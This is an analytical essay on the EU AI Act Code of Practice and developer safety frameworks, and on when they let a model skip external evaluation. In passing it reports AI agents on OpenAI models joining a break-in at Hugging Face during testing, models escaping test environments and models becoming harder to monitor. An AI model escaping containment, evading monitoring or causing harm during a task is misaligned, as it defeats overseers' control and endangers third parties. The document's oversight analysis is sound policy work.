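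Defenders of flexible rules can reasonably argue that no single number of samples or level of accuracy would suit every device the FDA's guidance covers, from stents to software that simulates a patient's heart. A fixed threshold could be too easy for a high-risk device and needlessly strict for a low-risk one. The FDA encourages manufacturers to submit their plans before they generate the evidence, which gives reviewers a chance to object if a plan's highest level of rigour is only five samples. This early review also makes it harder for manufacturers to lower a goal after seeing the results, but it is optional.

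London offers another defence, that documentation helps after an accident. Authorities can trace the development process, find where an error occurred and judge whether the manufacturer took proper care. The prospect of an investigation may encourage manufacturers to be honest. But the investigation comes only after somebody has been harmed, so it is a poor substitute for checking the simulator before release.

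Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people who know the system write them, so that they would help people think about risk. Weak arguments would then be easier to spot, though reviewers would still depend on the manufacturer's evidence.

Independent physical tests are a stronger check, because a manufacturer can't pass them by improving its documents. Their power depends on how many there are and who chooses them. Suppose 5% of the scenarios a car passes in simulation would end in failure on a track. An assessor who picked 20 of the passed scenarios at random would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would need 59 for a 95% chance. If the manufacturer picked the scenarios, it could choose ones it had already tried on a track, and even 59 passes would reveal little about the rest.

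## What the EU Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks allow a model to skip

European rules also let developers skip independent tests for some AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of a chemical attack or a large-scale cyberattack. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must comply with the Act in some other way. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

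The chapter allows two kinds of substitution. Between full assessments, developers can use lighter tests to decide whether a model needs more scrutiny. They can also skip some of the outside checks if a new model is similar enough to one already assessed.

### Light tests between full assessments

Before releasing a model in the EU, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them and start again. In this full assessment, evaluators must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and give the model the tools it will have in use. They also need enough time, and the Code lists 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

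The results must have "external validity", meaning they can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is. Such documentation is weaker than a set of paired tests, because the software company could document that its copied servers have no live traffic without finding out that traffic makes the agent's commands time out.

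Between full assessments, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, which do not have to meet this standard. It runs them at trigger points, which might be every three months, every doubling of training compute or every time a new group of users gets access. The developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, but the Code sets no minimum frequency or pass mark.

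If the light tests, monitoring after release or serious incidents give cause for concern, the developer must widen or deepen its assessment or carry out a full one. Suppose a model's score on a quick hacking benchmark goes from 20% to 24% at one trigger point and then to 45% at the next. The developer should then bring in experts instead of waiting for the release. If the benchmark had missed the improvement, the full assessment might still catch it.

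That backstop comes too late for harm during development. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. A light test that misses a dangerous ability can therefore lead to harm even if the developer never skips a full assessment.

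### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The second substitution depends on a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have undergone a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about it, including its architecture, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

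A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" with regard to one systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

1. **Scenarios:** the developer has identified the new model's risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. **Benchmarks:** on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
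3. **Other differences:** the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The two models can have quite different architectures, provided that the developer knows enough about the reference model and the new model meets all three conditions.

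| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model for a risk | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its written reasoning | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
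| Publish a summary of the model's report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | The model is similarly safe |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework, where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | All the developer's models are similarly safe |

The Code mainly exempts a similarly safe model from scrutiny by outsiders. No measure explicitly exempts it from the developer's own evaluations, and the developer must still monitor the model, report serious incidents and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

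A developer can also go without external evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

#### How much a benchmark comparison can show

How strict the benchmark condition is depends on the size of the benchmark. Suppose the reference model solves 40% of 200 hacking tasks, and a new model's true success rate is 5 percentage points higher. If chance affects the two scores independently, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the better model would score no higher than the reference model about one time in six.

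The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for such errors but doesn't specify how wide. The new model would need to score about 8 points lower on this benchmark for the developer to be 95% confident that it is no better. On a benchmark with 5,000 tasks, 1.6 points would be enough. Few developers release a successor that is clearly worse, so a strict margin would limit the exemption mostly to smaller models and narrow updates.

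### A successor with new tools

Suppose the developer of the software company's model releases a successor. Both versions solve 40% of the hacking tasks and do equally well on general benchmarks. But the old model could only write code in a chat window, while the new one can open a terminal on a remote server and work there unaided for hours.

With the old model, an attacker had to run the code on the target, read the error messages and ask for corrections. The new model could do all of this itself. That is a materially different scenario, and the developer can easily foresee it, so the new model fails the first condition for cyberattacks.

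It may still pass the second condition if a model can answer the benchmark's questions without a terminal. But the comparison falls under the same measure as the developer's other evaluations, and the standard for those includes giving the model the tools it is expected to have in use. If the developer followed that standard and used tasks that benefit from a terminal, the scores might no longer match.

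The third condition is less clear. It lists differences in capabilities, tendencies and safeguards but not in "affordances", which include access to tools under the Code, so a developer might argue that the terminal does not count. The argument would probably fail because the condition also excludes a model if there are other reasonable grounds to believe its risk has increased.

The developer therefore has to find external evaluators for the risk of cyberattacks. It might still skip them for harmful manipulation, since a terminal adds little to a model's ability to persuade people. Adding the terminal to the old model instead of releasing a new one would not avoid the problem, because the Code lists additional tools as a reason to update a model's report, and the developer would have to complete a full assessment before offering the change to customers.

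So the rule works in this case because the developer knows about the terminal and can see why it matters. A less obvious change would be harder to catch. Suppose the developer doubles the amount of text the model can process at once. Scores on short benchmark tasks stay the same, but the model can now keep track of an attack that takes several days. If the developer sees the change as a convenience for people with long documents, it may not foresee any new scenario, and there would be no external evaluator to point one out.

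### Trigger tests in developers' own frameworks

Developers were using trigger tests before the Code existed. They revise their frameworks often, so the rules below apply to the versions named and may have changed since.

| Framework | What triggers deeper testing | What lets the developer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Automated tests indicate at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation have accumulated | Neither has happened since the last comprehensive assessment |
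| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A score on an automated test reaches a level set in advance, or an internal safety group wants more evidence | The group decides that the evidence shows no dangerous capability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | The model does not reach the alert level on early-warning tests |

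Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It is a convenient trigger for new evaluations because a developer can estimate it without testing every dangerous ability, but it would not change if the model were given access to a terminal. OpenAI's framework addresses such changes more directly because it also applies to significant new features that make earlier capability reports out of date.

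Anthropic's rule compared each model with the last one that had undergone comprehensive testing, which was not necessarily its immediate predecessor. Suppose a developer comprehensively tests one model and then releases two more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. Neither increase reaches the fourfold trigger on its own, but the second new model has nine times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested one, so it needs a comprehensive assessment.

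The Code is less clear on whether a similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next one. It requires a reference model released after the Code's publication to have completed the full assessment, and a similarly safe model has completed all but the parts it may skip. If that is enough, a developer could disregard a minor gain at every release, and after ten releases the combined gains might no longer be minor. The safer reading is that a reference model must have had no exemptions. The Code gives this reading some support, because it describes a model that loses its similarly safe status as still having to complete the exempted or reduced parts of the assessment.

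The Code also does not require developers to set the margin for similarity in advance. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks under the Code has a section on similarly safe models. A company could use that section to commit to specific benchmarks and a margin before it knows the new model's scores.

#### A threshold ruled out by a staff survey

Trigger tests are of little use once a model reaches the top of the scale. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that ability.

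Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The survey has an advantage over a benchmark, because the employees had used the model for the kind of work in question. But it is weak evidence for ruling out a threshold. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The main problem, which a larger survey would not solve, is that the survey measures opinions about the model's ability. Experts can be wrong about this, as the forecasts for the biology trial showed. Anthropic's employees also had a financial interest in the answer.

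A direct test would give the model several weeks of a junior researcher's work and have people judge the results without knowing who did it. That would take much longer than a survey, and the company would have to repeat it for later models.

### Arguments for letting models skip checks

The Code justifies these exemptions by the principle of proportionality, under which scrutiny should match the risk and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. If outside experts have just examined a model and the company releases a smaller version that scores lower on every relevant benchmark, another external evaluation would probably reveal little.

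Expert time is also limited. The Code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a developer releases ten versions a year and external evaluators spend 20 business days per risk on each version, the testing takes 800 working days a year, or more than three teams working full time for one developer. Testing minor updates leaves evaluators less time for the models most likely to have new abilities.

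A strict rule could also slow the release of safety improvements. If every update needed a month of outside testing, a developer might delay a version that refuses dangerous requests more often. The Code reduces this problem by exempting models that are at least as safe as their predecessors.

### Arguments against

The main objection is that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in risk. Benchmarks can miss a new ability, and a formula that worked for earlier models can fail for a stronger one, as the previous sections showed. The Code's other two conditions are meant to catch what benchmarks miss, but they cover only what the developer foresees or already knows. External evaluators are valuable partly because they notice things the developer has not. Letting the developer's judgement determine whether they take part is therefore a weakness of the rule.

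In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results. For the similarity rule, the AI Office could rerun the benchmarks on both models, which would check the scores but not whether the developer had chosen the right benchmarks.

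Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers can make choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. This is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they must record their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The criticism applies better to public disclosure, since the developer of a similarly safe model does not have to publish even a summary of its report. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to check the comparison.

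newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing because global competition is so fierce. A company under such pressure has a reason to interpret "minor" and "negligible" broadly.

Both sides could accept random audits like those described earlier for skipped A/B tests. Having external evaluators test two of every ten similarly safe releases would cost 80% less than testing them all. The Code does not require such audits.

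### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

The next day, it published a report of a July meeting with companies that had signed the Code. One subject was "marginal-risk" clauses, which typically let a developer relax its safeguards because other companies' models already pose a similar risk. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The similarity rule differs because its reference model must meet safety conditions, but both use a comparison with another model to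 justify less protection. The AI Office might therefore read the similarity rule narrowly too.

Its first formal requests for information followed later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, the main areas where a similarly safe model has lighter duties. ECO reports that by early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

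On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring to catch problems that a skipped evaluation would have found. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

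The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. To make external evaluation more reliable, it also published a report in October on a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Experts from 19 organisations had discussed the proposal in July, and some asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence.

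None of these published steps settles how similar two models must be, or whether one similarly safe model can serve as the reference for another. A workshop planned for January 2027 will discuss "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as employees (the European Commission's *Call for participants*). The workshop could lead to a better way of checking claims of similarity, because evaluators with that access could see a new model's internal test results and planned tools before the developer decided that it was similar to the old one.
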